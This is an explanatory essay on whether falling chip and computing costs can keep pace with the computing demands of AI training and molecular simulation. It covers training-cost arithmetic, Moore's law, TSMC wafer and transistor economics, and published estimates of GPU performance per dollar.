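# Whether the falling cost of computation can keep pace with demand from AI training and molecular modelling

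## What it would mean for cheaper computing to keep pace

The cost of computation, meaning the price of having a machine carry out a given amount of arithmetic, has fallen through most of the history of electronic computers. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, cite estimates that the arithmetic a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s, though only every three to five years in the decade before they wrote. Meanwhile, developers of artificial intelligence use far more computing for their largest models than they did a few years ago, and chemists and biologists who model molecules on computers could use more than they have. People in both fields often say that expensive computing is what holds them back, and many hope that cheaper chips will solve the problem. That hope combines several claims, and a few terms must be defined before those claims can be tested.

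### Chips, operations and the jobs that use them

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying an electronic circuit made mostly of transistors. These are tiny switches that a voltage turns on or off, and a current AI chip has tens of billions of them or more. Adding even two small numbers takes a group of transistors wired together according to the rules of logic, as Bramhavar (2023) illustrates in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once.

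A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Lohn and Musser estimate that a standard laptop would need several thousand years to perform that many. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3.

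A FLOP is not quite a fixed unit, because chips can store numbers at different lengths. These number formats include FP32, which uses 32 bits (binary digits) for each number, FP16, which uses 16, and FP4, which uses four. Shorter numbers take less memory and chips process them faster, but they are less precise. Any statement about the cost of computation therefore depends on the format. Lohn and Musser found that the A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, offered only five percent more 32-bit operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017. Over roughly the same years, Nvidia's use of shorter numbers let its newest processors train models two to three times faster. Buyers saw real progress only if their work could tolerate lower precision.

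An AI model gets its abilities through training. The model is a network of simple processing nodes, and each connection between nodes has a strength, called its weight. The training program feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), repeating this over very large collections of data. Training compute is the total number of operations training uses. Running the finished model for users is a separate cost.

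Molecular simulation works quite differently. In its most direct form, molecular dynamics, a program starts from the positions of all the atoms in, for example, a protein and the water around it. It calculates the force on each atom from all the others, works out from Newton's second law how each atom will move, updates every position and velocity, and begins again. *Recent Applications of In Silico Approaches for Studying Receptor Mutations* gives the equation at the centre of this loop:

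m · d²r/dt² = −∂U/∂r

Here m is the mass of one atom, r its position, t the time, and U the potential energy of the whole system, which depends on the positions of all the atoms. Each pass through the loop moves the simulation forward by only a few femtoseconds (1 femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), because a step has to be shorter than the fastest vibration in the molecule. The events that interest biologists, such as a protein changing shape, usually take microseconds or longer. At two femtoseconds a step, simulating one microsecond takes 500 million passes, and each pass depends on the result of the one before. Simulations of such events take several weeks or months even on high-performance computers, according to *Molecular Simulations of Polymer‐based Drug Nanocarriers*.

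### The claim as five premises

The claim is that AI developers and scientists are short of computing, that chips keep getting cheaper, and that the shortage will therefore eventually end. This argument needs five premises.

1. Transistors get cheaper to make.
2. Because transistors get cheaper, operations get cheaper.
3. Because operations get cheaper, buyers pay less for them.
4. The price of computing falls at least as fast as the need for computing grows.
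5. The computing bill is what limits AI, molecular modelling and drug discovery.

Cheaper transistors may not make computing cheaper for buyers. A chip also needs memory and packaging, so the cost of an operation may not fall with the cost of transistors. Even if a manufacturer's costs fall, it may not lower its prices if it has few rivals. Some people think that costs have already stopped falling at the early stages, before manufacturers set prices. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, holds that more performance now costs more for the first time in history, in a statement quoted in PublicTechnology's *Government R&D unit unveils £42m project to ‘redefine’ computing and cut costs* (2024).

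The fourth premise compares how fast the price of computation falls with how fast demand for it grows. It would be false if demand grew faster, even if chipmakers cut the price of an operation every year.

The fifth premise concerns the bottleneck, meaning the input whose increase would most raise output if all other inputs stayed the same. Researchers who run simulations often say that computing is their bottleneck. Harvey and De Fabritiis (2012), in *High-throughput molecular dynamics*, call the cost of hardware and electricity the true limiting factor, and Rossetti and Mandelli, in *How exascale computing can shape drug design*, write that the need to get through many molecules confines drug designers mainly to methods that need little computing but have low accuracy. These claims are about methods, however, and a method can be short of computing while the project that uses it waits for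 something else, such as laboratory tests. In that case, the first four premises could all be true and still no additional drugs would result. It is also possible that computing is the bottleneck and its price falls too slowly to match demand, but the field might still advance because somebody pays the growing bill.

### The growth identity

One piece of arithmetic governs the fourth premise. The bill for a job equals the computing it uses divided by the computing that a dollar buys. Comparing one year with the next gives

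growth of the bill = growth of computing used ÷ growth of computing per dollar

where each growth is a multiple, so that 5 means five times as much as the year before.

Suppose that the largest AI training runs use 5 times as much computing each year and that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much. The cost of the largest run is then multiplied by 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3, each year. After five years, the largest run uses 3,125 times as much computing and a dollar buys 7.6 times as much, so if the largest run cost $1 million at the start, it now costs about $411 million. At the same prices, a job that needs a fixed amount of computing gets a third cheaper every year and costs a tenth as much after a little under six years.

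The round numbers are close to measured ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that training costs grow 3.4 times a year, near the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports. Exact agreement would be a coincidence, since the two trends cover different years and both are uncertain. Epoch AI's range is 4 to 6 times a year for training compute and 1.36 to 1.66 for chips. Combining the extremes of those ranges gives cost growth of 2.4 to 4.4 times a year, so training costs would more than double each year even at the low end.

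When use of computing grows very fast, falling prices hardly delay the point at which it becomes unaffordable. Lohn and Musser extended a trend that OpenAI had identified in 2018, in which the computing behind the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. With computing at a constant price, the bill for the largest model would have passed the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States in June 2026. If computing per dollar doubled every four years, that would have happened in November 2026. Even sustained rapid progress in chips, with computing per dollar doubling every two years, would have delayed it by only 11 months, to May 2027. Lohn and Musser offered the calculation as evidence that the trend had to break, and did not expect anyone to spend such sums.

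The identity holds only if both terms on the right measure the same thing. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* counts 32-bit operations at a chip's theoretical peak speed, divides by the inflation-adjusted purchase price, and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's measured performance. Real jobs also run below the peak, which distorts the calculated growth rate only if the shortfall changes from year to year. Chips that always reach 40% of their peak make every bill two and a half times larger but don't change how fast bills grow.

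The price of computing and the amount used are also not independent. When a dollar buys more computing, people often find more uses for it, so a fall in price may itself increase the amount they use. The identity gives the resulting bill but can't be used to determine what caused it.

### Three senses of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can mean at least three things, and each sets a different condition.

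In the strictest sense, keeping pace means that the cost of the largest job stays flat. Computing per dollar then has to grow as fast as the amount of computing that job uses. With the round numbers above, that means growing fivefold a year instead of one and a half times. The fourth premise requires this when applied to the largest job.

A much easier condition to meet is that the cost of a fixed job falls, which any growth in computing per dollar satisfies. This condition matters to someone who wants to repeat last year's simulation or train a model the same size as last year's.

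Keeping pace can also mean that spending on computing grows no faster than the budgets that fund it, which depends on investors, governments and customers as much as on chips. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) applied this test to OpenAI's trend. He took the computing used in the largest experiments to grow about tenfold a year and the cost of a unit of computing to fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and concluded that the cost of the largest experiments would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The exact figures are 1.05 to 1.3; a footnote in the essay confuses years per tenfold rise with tenfold rises per year, which changes the result little.) He started from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that taught itself the board game Go, at a cost of perhaps $10 million. At that rate, a single experiment would cost $20 billion, roughly the whole yearly research budget of Amazon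 or Google at the time, within 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, within five to six years.

That did not happen, because growth in computing use slowed from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A 2021 forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, dates the end of the old trend to about when OpenAI published it. Lohn and Musser describe the trend as continuing more or less up to GPT-3, but their own numbers fit the post better. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days (one such day is the work of a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 24 hours), compared with 20,000 on the trendline. Expense, a limited supply of chips, and the difficulty of making thousands of processors work together could each have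 caused the slowdown, and Lohn and Musser list all three.

### One laboratory in one year

A hypothetical laboratory can show how much the three answers differ. Each year it trains one AI model, the largest it can, and its chemists run the same standard protein simulation to check their methods. Each year its training run uses five times as much computing as the year before, and a dollar buys one and a half times as much. The budget in the last row covers all of the laboratory's computing.

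| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $10 million | $33 million | $111 million |
| Standard simulation | $300,000 | $200,000 | $133,000 |
| Computing budget | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million |

In year 2, the head of training would say cheaper computing is failing to keep pace, because her bill has more than tripled. The head of chemistry would say it is keeping pace very well, because his bill has fallen by a third. The finance director would say it is keeping pace for now, because investors have quadrupled the budget, which easily covers the bills. By year 3 the finance director has changed her mind, because the budget grew by only a quarter and no longer covers the training run, even though computing per dollar improved as much as it had the year before.

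The chemist's optimistic answer holds only if he does the same work every year. If he simulated ten proteins of the same size in year 2 instead of one, his bill would rise from $300,000 to $2 million, and he would give the same answer as the head of training.

A single large breakthrough in hardware would help the laboratory for longer, but not permanently. ARIA's nearly £100 million *Scaling Compute* programme aims to cut the cost of AI hardware more than a thousandfold. If a thousandfold cut arrived all at once in year 2, the $33 million training run would cost $33,000. If use and prices then followed the same trends as before, the cost would return to $33 million in just under six years.

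## What a transistor costs to make

People who expect transistors to keep getting cheaper usually point to Moore's law. Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, originally made a claim about cost, but the law is popularly understood to mean that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, or every 18 months. That alone would not make transistors cheaper, because the chip might also cost twice as much.

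### Moore's cheapest chip

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components per chip would minimise the cost of each component. The silicon and the package around it cost about the same however few components they carry, so adding components at first lowers the cost of each. But each extra component is another chance for a defect, and eventually the manufacturer has to throw away so many chips that the cost per component rises. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

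Moore observed that the number of components per chip at which each component cost least had roughly doubled every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of his prediction, he based this trend on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. He extended it to predict 65,000 components per chip by 1975. He also predicted that a component would cost a tenth as much in 1970 as in 1965, a fall of 37% a year.

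Later versions of Moore's law kept the doubling but dropped the condition that the cost per component be at its minimum. In 1975, Moore lengthened the predicted doubling time to two years. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020) traces the 18-month version to memory chips, whose makers for many years released a new generation with four times the capacity every three years.

### From a wafer to a transistor

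Manufacturers make advanced chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across that each hold many copies of the same chip. They cut the wafer into these copies, called dies, and discard the ones that don't work. The share that works is the yield. The cost of one working transistor is

c = W / (n × Y × A × D)

where W is the cost of the processed wafer, n the number of dies on it, Y the yield, A the area of a die, and D the density, meaning the number of transistors per unit of area. The dies together cover nearly the whole wafer, so n × A is close to its area of 70,700 mm², and

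c ≈ W / (70,700 mm² × Y × D)

For example, if a wafer costs $17,000, holds 100 million transistors per square millimetre and has a yield of 50%, a billion working transistors cost about $4.80. With a yield of 90% they would cost $2.67.

The area of a die no longer appears in the second formula, but it still affects the yield. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and a single defect ruins a die, so Y = e^(−A × d), where d is the number of defects per unit area. With one defect per 10 cm², the yield is 90% for a die of 1 cm² and 45% for a die of 8 cm², about the size of a large AI chip. Manufacturers recover part of this loss by switching off the faulty parts of a chip and selling it as a lesser model.

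Flamm uses a similar formula to explain why transistors got cheaper for so long. Until the mid-1990s, a new process node (a generation of manufacturing technology) arrived about every three years. Each node cut the length of the smallest feature by 30%, which halved the area of a transistor. Processing a given area of silicon became only slightly more expensive, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, which spread the cost of each step over more chips. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by about half every three years, or 21% a year. When nodes began to arrive every two years, the rate rose to almost 30% a year.

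### The stall at 28 nanometres

Around 2012, several companies that design chips but outsource their manufacture began to complain that new nodes no longer made transistors cheaper. Flamm lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom among them. Nvidia and AMD skipped the node after 28 nm and kept their graphics chips at 28 nm for five years. In 2015, Samsung's head of marketing for contract manufacturing said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising.

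Milind Shah of Google also said, in a 2023 course at IEDM, a conference for chip engineers, that the cost of a transistor used to fall by 30% with each generation but that this stalled at 28 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* includes his chart, in which the cost of 100 million transistors, relative to 28 nm, is flat or rising after that node. Zvi Or-Bach, who publicised the chart, had made the same claim in 2014. He has a commercial interest in it, because he runs a company that develops ways to stack circuits in layers as an alternative to shrinking them.

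Flamm advises caution about charts of this kind because their publishers rarely state which products, volumes and costs they assume. He suspects that chip designers' charts include design costs, while manufacturers' charts leave them out. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* objects that high-end desktop processors would cost several thousand dollars if transistors had stopped getting cheaper. Shop prices also depend on profit margins, so this can't show that costs fell at every node, but it's a reason to doubt that they never fell.

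Intel published the most optimistic figures. In 2015 it told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by 38% between its 22 nm and 14 nm nodes and would fall by another 41% at 10 nm. Flamm doesn't trust this series. The one Intel showed investors in 2012 had costs falling by about 30% a year in the early 2000s and then by only 18% a year. The 2015 version put the earlier falls at 12 to 18% a year, which made the latest falls look like an acceleration. Intel also seems to have switched to a theoretical measure of density that ignores the space real chips need for wiring. Its 10 nm chips arrived two years later than it had forecast, which reduces the predicted fall from 21% a year to just under 10%.

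The price indexes in Flamm's paper also show a slowdown, though they aren't a direct test of the 28 nm claim. An index of what contract manufacturers charge for wafers, adjusted for quality, fell by 16% in 2005 and by 8% in 2010, the last year it covers. Memory prices fell by 27 to 38% a year between 2005 and 2011, depending on the index. Over the next five years, the same indexes ranged from a 2% annual rise to a 14% annual fall. But by then three companies made most of the world's memory chips, so weaker competition may have kept prices up. Flamm concludes that the fall in manufacturing costs slowed greatly, which is a more careful claim than Shah's and fits the evidence better.

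Later estimates also show little change in the cost of a transistor. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, modelled prices at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips under contract. In 2020, CSET estimated that a wafer cost $9,346 at 7 nm and $16,988 at 5 nm, and that a large chip with the same circuitry cost $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. Jones, whose company IC Knowledge sells a competing model, objected in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) that CSET's price at 5 nm was too high, which would mean that transistors did get somewhat cheaper.

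The analysts Patel and Ahmad (2022) estimated in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* that a wafer made on N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3 nm node, costs about 35% more than one made on N5, its 5 nm node. The densest design fits 56% more transistors into the same area, which makes each one about 13% cheaper. A typical chip gains only 30% in density, so its cost per transistor stays about the same.

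### From N3 to N2

TSMC began volume production of its next node, N2, in 2025. It negotiates wafer prices privately, so outsiders rely on press reports and commercial estimates. According to EE Times' *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors* (2025), an N3 wafer costs about $20,000 and an N2 wafer would cost $30,000 or more.

TSMC does publish density figures. It gives N2P, the version that it expects most N2 customers to use, 1.15 times the chip density of N3E. If yield doesn't change, the cost per transistor changes by

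1.50 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30

or a rise of 30%.

The density figure depends on what the chip contains. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's "chip density" assumes a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM (memory built into the processor) and 20% analog circuits. TSMC puts the gain for logic alone at 1.2 times, which would raise the cost by 25%. Memory lowers the average because it has almost stopped shrinking. Lammers, reporting on TSMC's presentation of N2, puts its SRAM density at 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 19% more than the 32 of N5, two generations earlier.

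The price is much less certain than the density. PhoneArena, a phone news site, repeated a Taiwanese report that N2 wafers would cost only 10 to 20% more than N3 wafers, or $22,000 to $24,000. The cost per transistor would then change by between −4% and +4%. PhoneArena concluded that it would not rise, but it would if N2 wafers cost more than $23,000. The same article also gives alternative prices of $30,000 for N2 and $25,000 to $27,000 already for N3. With those prices, the two camps agree about N2 but disagree about N3. TSMC now raises its prices every year, according to TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), so the reports may have used N3 prices from different dates.

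Hutcheson recalls in *Moore's Law broken?* that in the 1990s Moore expected his law to fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%. A 50% increase in wafer cost would put N2 over that limit, but a 20% increase would not. Hutcheson thinks the classic version of the law is already broken. He argues that inflation of 4% a year adds 8.2% to costs over two years, so if density grows by only 7%, the cost per transistor must rise. That is correct in current dollars, but after adjusting for inflation, the transistor would be about 7% cheaper.

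### A16 and the largest AI chips

A16, which TSMC planned to have ready for production in 2026, looks worse. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper China Times that an A16 wafer may cost up to $45,000, 50% more than the $30,000 it gives for N2. TSMC claims A16 has at most 1.10 times the chip density of N2P. The table applies the same calculation to each recent step, with yield held constant.

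| Step | Wafer price | Density | Cost per transistor | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm to 5 nm | +82% | +78% | +2% | CSET |
| N5 to N3E, densest design | +35% | +56% | −13% | Patel and Ahmad |
| N5 to N3E, typical chip | +35% | +30% | +4% | Patel and Ahmad |
| N3 to N2, low report | +10% to +20% | +15% | −4% to +4% | PhoneArena |
| N3 to N2, high report | +50% | +15% | +30% | EE Times |
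| N2 to A16 | up to +50% | up to +10% | about +36% | HWCooling |

Bajarin (2026) makes the most detailed public claim that costs are now rising, in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*. His model, built at the market research firm Creative Strategies, estimates the cost of a billion transistors on a very large AI chip made as a single die. The estimate rises from about $5.4 at N5 to about $11 at A16, within a range from the high single digits to the low teens. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than about its exact level, because he had to piece the inputs together from many sources. Creative Strategies sells the full model and its methodology to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate. It also sells them advice on which semiconductor stocks to hold.

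The figures above allow a rough check. A typical chip on A16 should be about 1.3 × 1.15 × 1.10 = 1.64 times as dense as one on N5. A $45,000 A16 wafer would cost 2.8 times as much as an N5 wafer, which HWCooling puts at $16,000. If yield stayed the same, Bajarin's $5.4 would become about $9.2. Reaching $11 would require a lower yield or a less dense design, both of which are plausible for a very large die on a new process. If an A16 wafer cost $35,000, the result would be about $7.2. The cost rises in both cases, but how much it rises depends mostly on a wafer price that TSMC has not confirmed.

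### Why wafers became so expensive

Until about 2002, larger wafers periodically offset the rising cost of each new node. The industry expected to move from 300 mm to 450 mm wafers around 2012, but it never did. Meanwhile, chipmaking machines became far more expensive. The newer type of lithography machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to project a circuit's pattern onto the wafer, costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware. The first version of TSMC's N3 node used EUV for about 25 layers of the chip, almost twice as many as N5. TSMC cut this to 19 in N3E, partly by giving up the first version's small reduction in the size of memory cells.

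N2 also uses a new kind of transistor, called gate-all-around. Its gate, the part that switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on all four sides, which reduces leakage. A16 also moves the power lines to the back of the wafer. Bajarin estimates that manufacturers could reuse 60 to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition, but that these two changes make much of that equipment obsolete. He puts the cost of building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at about $16 billion for N5 and $28 to $30 billion for N2 and A16.

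Companies convert these sums into a cost per wafer through depreciation, which charges a share of an asset's purchase price to each year of its use. Jones reports that TSMC writes off equipment over five years and buildings over ten, and Patel and Ahmad estimate that equipment makes up about 80% of the cost of a new factory. If everything is new and the factory runs at full capacity, depreciation comes to about $4,800 per wafer at N5 and $8,700 at N2. The $3,900 difference would account for 28% to 65% of the rise in wafer price, from $16,000 at N5 to between $22,000 and $30,000 at N2.

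Some costs don't depend on how many wafers a customer buys. Each design needs its own set of masks, the stencils that lithography machines use. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm, according to estimates that Flamm cites. An $18 million set adds $3,600 to the cost of each wafer if a company needs 5,000 wafers, but only $180 if it needs 100,000. Designing a chip costs even more, up to $725 million on N2 according to HWCooling, or $725 per chip if the company sells a million. A new node can therefore make transistors cheaper for a company like Intel, which sold hundreds of millions of processors a year, but more expensive for a small company using the same technology.

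### Price and manufacturing cost

Most of the wafer figures above are prices or estimates of prices, but the premise is about what a transistor costs to make. TSMC's prices also have to cover research, administration and profit. PhoneArena reports that TSMC aims for a gross margin of 53%, so an average wafer selling for $20,000 would cost about $9,400 to make. If an N2 wafer cost 30% more to make than an N3 wafer and TSMC charged 50% more for it, TSMC's cost per transistor would rise by 13% and its customers' by 30%.

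TSMC also earns a higher margin on older nodes. According to Jones, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half once the equipment is fully depreciated, and TSMC doesn't pass all of this saving on. When N2 went on sale, N3 had already been in production for about three years, so their manufacturing costs may well have differed by more than their prices. Part of the cost gap will close when TSMC finishes writing off the N2 equipment.

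Transistors still get cheaper to make as a node ages, since a five-year-old node costs far less to run than it did at first. Customers may see little of that saving, especially while TSMC raises its prices every year. Costs also vary by location. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has said that chips from TSMC's factory in Arizona cost 5 to 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. TechInsights has modelled 5 nm wafer costs by factory location, size and age, but sells the results only to subscribers.

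Companies still move to new nodes even when transistors don't get cheaper, because the transistors improve. TSMC says N2P is 18% faster than N3E at the same power, or uses 36% less power at the same speed. If a buyer could use all the extra speed, a transistor that cost 4% more would still do more work per dollar, but one that cost 30% more would do less.

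## Computing per dollar

Operations have become much cheaper since about 2012, even though transistors have not. The second premise, that operations get cheaper because transistors do, is therefore right about the result and wrong about the cause. The price of a chip's speed is the product of two factors:

chip price ÷ FLOP/s = (chip price ÷ transistors) × (transistors ÷ FLOP/s)

If the cost per transistor stops falling, a dollar buys more computing speed only when designers need fewer transistors for each operation per second. They have achieved this largely by giving up precision and flexibility that AI programs don't need, and some of those reductions can be made only once.

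### More operations from each transistor

The simplest method is to use shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers needs far fewer transistors than one that multiplies 32-bit numbers. As a rough rule, halving the length of the numbers doubles the operations per second. AI developers moved from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says there is little or no room to go further. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, so shorter numbers could bring only about another fourfold gain, even if models still worked with one-bit numbers.

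Designers also built circuits for one task. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication, which multiplies the rows of one table of numbers by the columns of another and adds up the products. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply two 4 × 4 tables and add a third, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle. The two tables contain only 32 numbers, and the circuit uses each of them four times, so it fetches less data and fewer instructions per operation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, found that Nvidia's best chip that year did 5.1 times as many 16-bit operations per second as AMD's best, which had no such circuits. Later tensor cores handle larger tables, but a chipmaker can switch from ordinary cores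 to matrix circuits only once.

Since 2020, tensor cores have also been able to skip zeros. This doubles their peak speed if at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero, a condition that not every model meets.

Nvidia's chips have also grown. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's largest dies are close to that limit. Its Blackwell chips, introduced in 2024, therefore join two dies with a fast connection so that they work as a single processor. Two dies do about twice the work of one but also need twice the silicon, so this raises a chip's performance more than its performance per dollar. Smaller dies have higher yields, which saves some money. Manufacturers can add more dies in future, as long as they can connect, power and cool them.

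Better packaging helps keep these circuits busy. The P100 of 2016 was Nvidia's first product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor. It could read 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice as much as any chip in Nvidia's previous data-centre generation.

One-time gains account for much of the thousandfold increase in AI performance that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented in 2024. The increase covers eight years, from the P100 to the B200, a Blackwell chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that it compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second that skip zeros. Shorter numbers account for a factor of 4 and skipping zeros for a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of about 130. If tensor cores contributed a factor of 5, as the comparison with AMD suggests, about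 26 remains for everything else, including the second die. The B200 costs about seven times as much as the P100 did, so the remaining gain per dollar is about 3.7 times in eight years, or 18% a year.

That estimate is rough. The factor of 26 includes later improvements to tensor cores, which may not continue, and the B200's price includes Nvidia's profit, which could shrink. When it introduced its hardware database, Epoch AI estimated that raw operations per second, excluding gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, grew around 20% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that the overall trend will continue at its past rate, and say that shorter number formats and multiple dies may soon bring diminishing returns.

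### Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025

The most detailed recent estimate of price-performance covers 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the chips sold by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

Each chip is therefore weighted by how much buyers spend on it. Performance is again peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the number format.

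Adjusted for inflation, computing per dollar grew by an estimated 49% a year (90% interval 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Without the adjustment, the rate is 45%.

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most spending went to Nvidia's H100, whose price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. At 2025 prices, the GB200 version offers about 1.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and the later GB300 about 2.3 times. Together they accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later.

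The 49% growth rate thus comes mostly from one change of generation, which makes it a weak basis for a forecast. It also depends on the method of calculation. A dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025, an increase of only 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the values stay flat for a while and then rise sharply.

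A longer comparison at first appears to support the higher figure. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, a gain of 49% a year over nine years.

However, the factor of 200 depends on 4-bit arithmetic. Multiplying speed by the number of bits cancels the advantage of shorter numbers only if halving their length exactly doubles the speed. The GB300's processor, the B300, does 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second but only 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, according to specifications that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite. Its score relative to the P100 is about 184 at 4 bits and 118 at 8 bits. For a buyer who needs 8 bits, the GB300's score per dollar is therefore about 21 times the P100's, a gain of 41% a year.

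Epoch AI's choice of prices also somewhat affects the result. It uses market prices for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100. Export rules also lowered the average in the first quarter of 2025, when buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. The H20 offers only a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and leaving it out would raise that quarter's average by 9%.

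The share of peak speed a buyer gets depends on software, memory and the connections between chips. The prices cover only the chip or its module, not the rest of the server.

### Why other estimates are lower

Published rates are easy to misread because some describe falling prices and others rising performance. In a model of the cost of storing AI-generated images, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, found that the price of 16-bit performance falls by 30% a year. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gave an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. If the price falls by 30%, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much, so the rate found by Zheng and colleagues is a 43% improvement in performance per dollar, compared with around 30% in Rahman.

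The estimates also treat tensor cores differently. In earlier work covering about 170 devices, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to operations with and without tensor cores, so neither trend included the performance gain from moving to tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted one trend to Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025, using tensor-core performance wherever a chip had them. They found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41% a year. For the best chip of each year, performance grew by 68.7% a year and price by 22.7%, which implies that performance per dollar grew by about 37% a year.

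Baily and colleagues found that computing prices fell by 24% a year, so a dollar bought 32% more computing each year. Their study combined GPUs for laptops, desktops and data centres, and excluded tensor cores. Our World in Data notes that its 32-bit series may also understate real performance, because modern AI training usually runs at lower precision.

The table gives all the rates as growth in performance per dollar.

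| Estimate | Hardware | Operations counted | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs | Shortest format each chip supports | 69% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by sales | Peak operations times bits | 49% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | 43% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | 41% |
| Baily and colleagues | GPUs of all kinds | 32-bit, without tensor cores | 32% |
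| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 32-bit | 31% |
| Rahman | AI accelerators | 16-bit | about 30% |

Even the 16-bit rates partly reflect the one-time switch to tensor cores. Zheng and colleagues give a price of $92 per trillion operations per second for the V100, the first chip with tensor cores, and about $18 for the B200. The price thus fell 21% a year over seven years, and performance per dollar rose 26% a year. Starting a year earlier, with the P100 at about $300, makes the fall 30% a year. A forecaster who uses the longer trend is in effect assuming that chip designers will find another improvement as large as the tensor core.

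### The split between 16-bit and 64-bit computing

Engineers and scientists often use 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Computing per dollar has improved much more slowly for 64-bit calculations. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs and found prices for about two-thirds of them. They treated chips with many 64-bit circuits separately from those with few.

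| Measure | Growth per chip per year | Doubling time per chip | Growth per dollar per year | Gain per dollar in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62% | 1.43 years | 41% | 31 times |
| FP32 | 51% | 1.67 years | 31% | 15 times |
| FP64, many circuits | 40% | 2.05 years | about 22% | 7 times |
| FP64, few circuits | 20% | 3.79 years | 5% | 1.6 times |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years | 9% | 2.4 times |
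| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 8% | 2.1 times |

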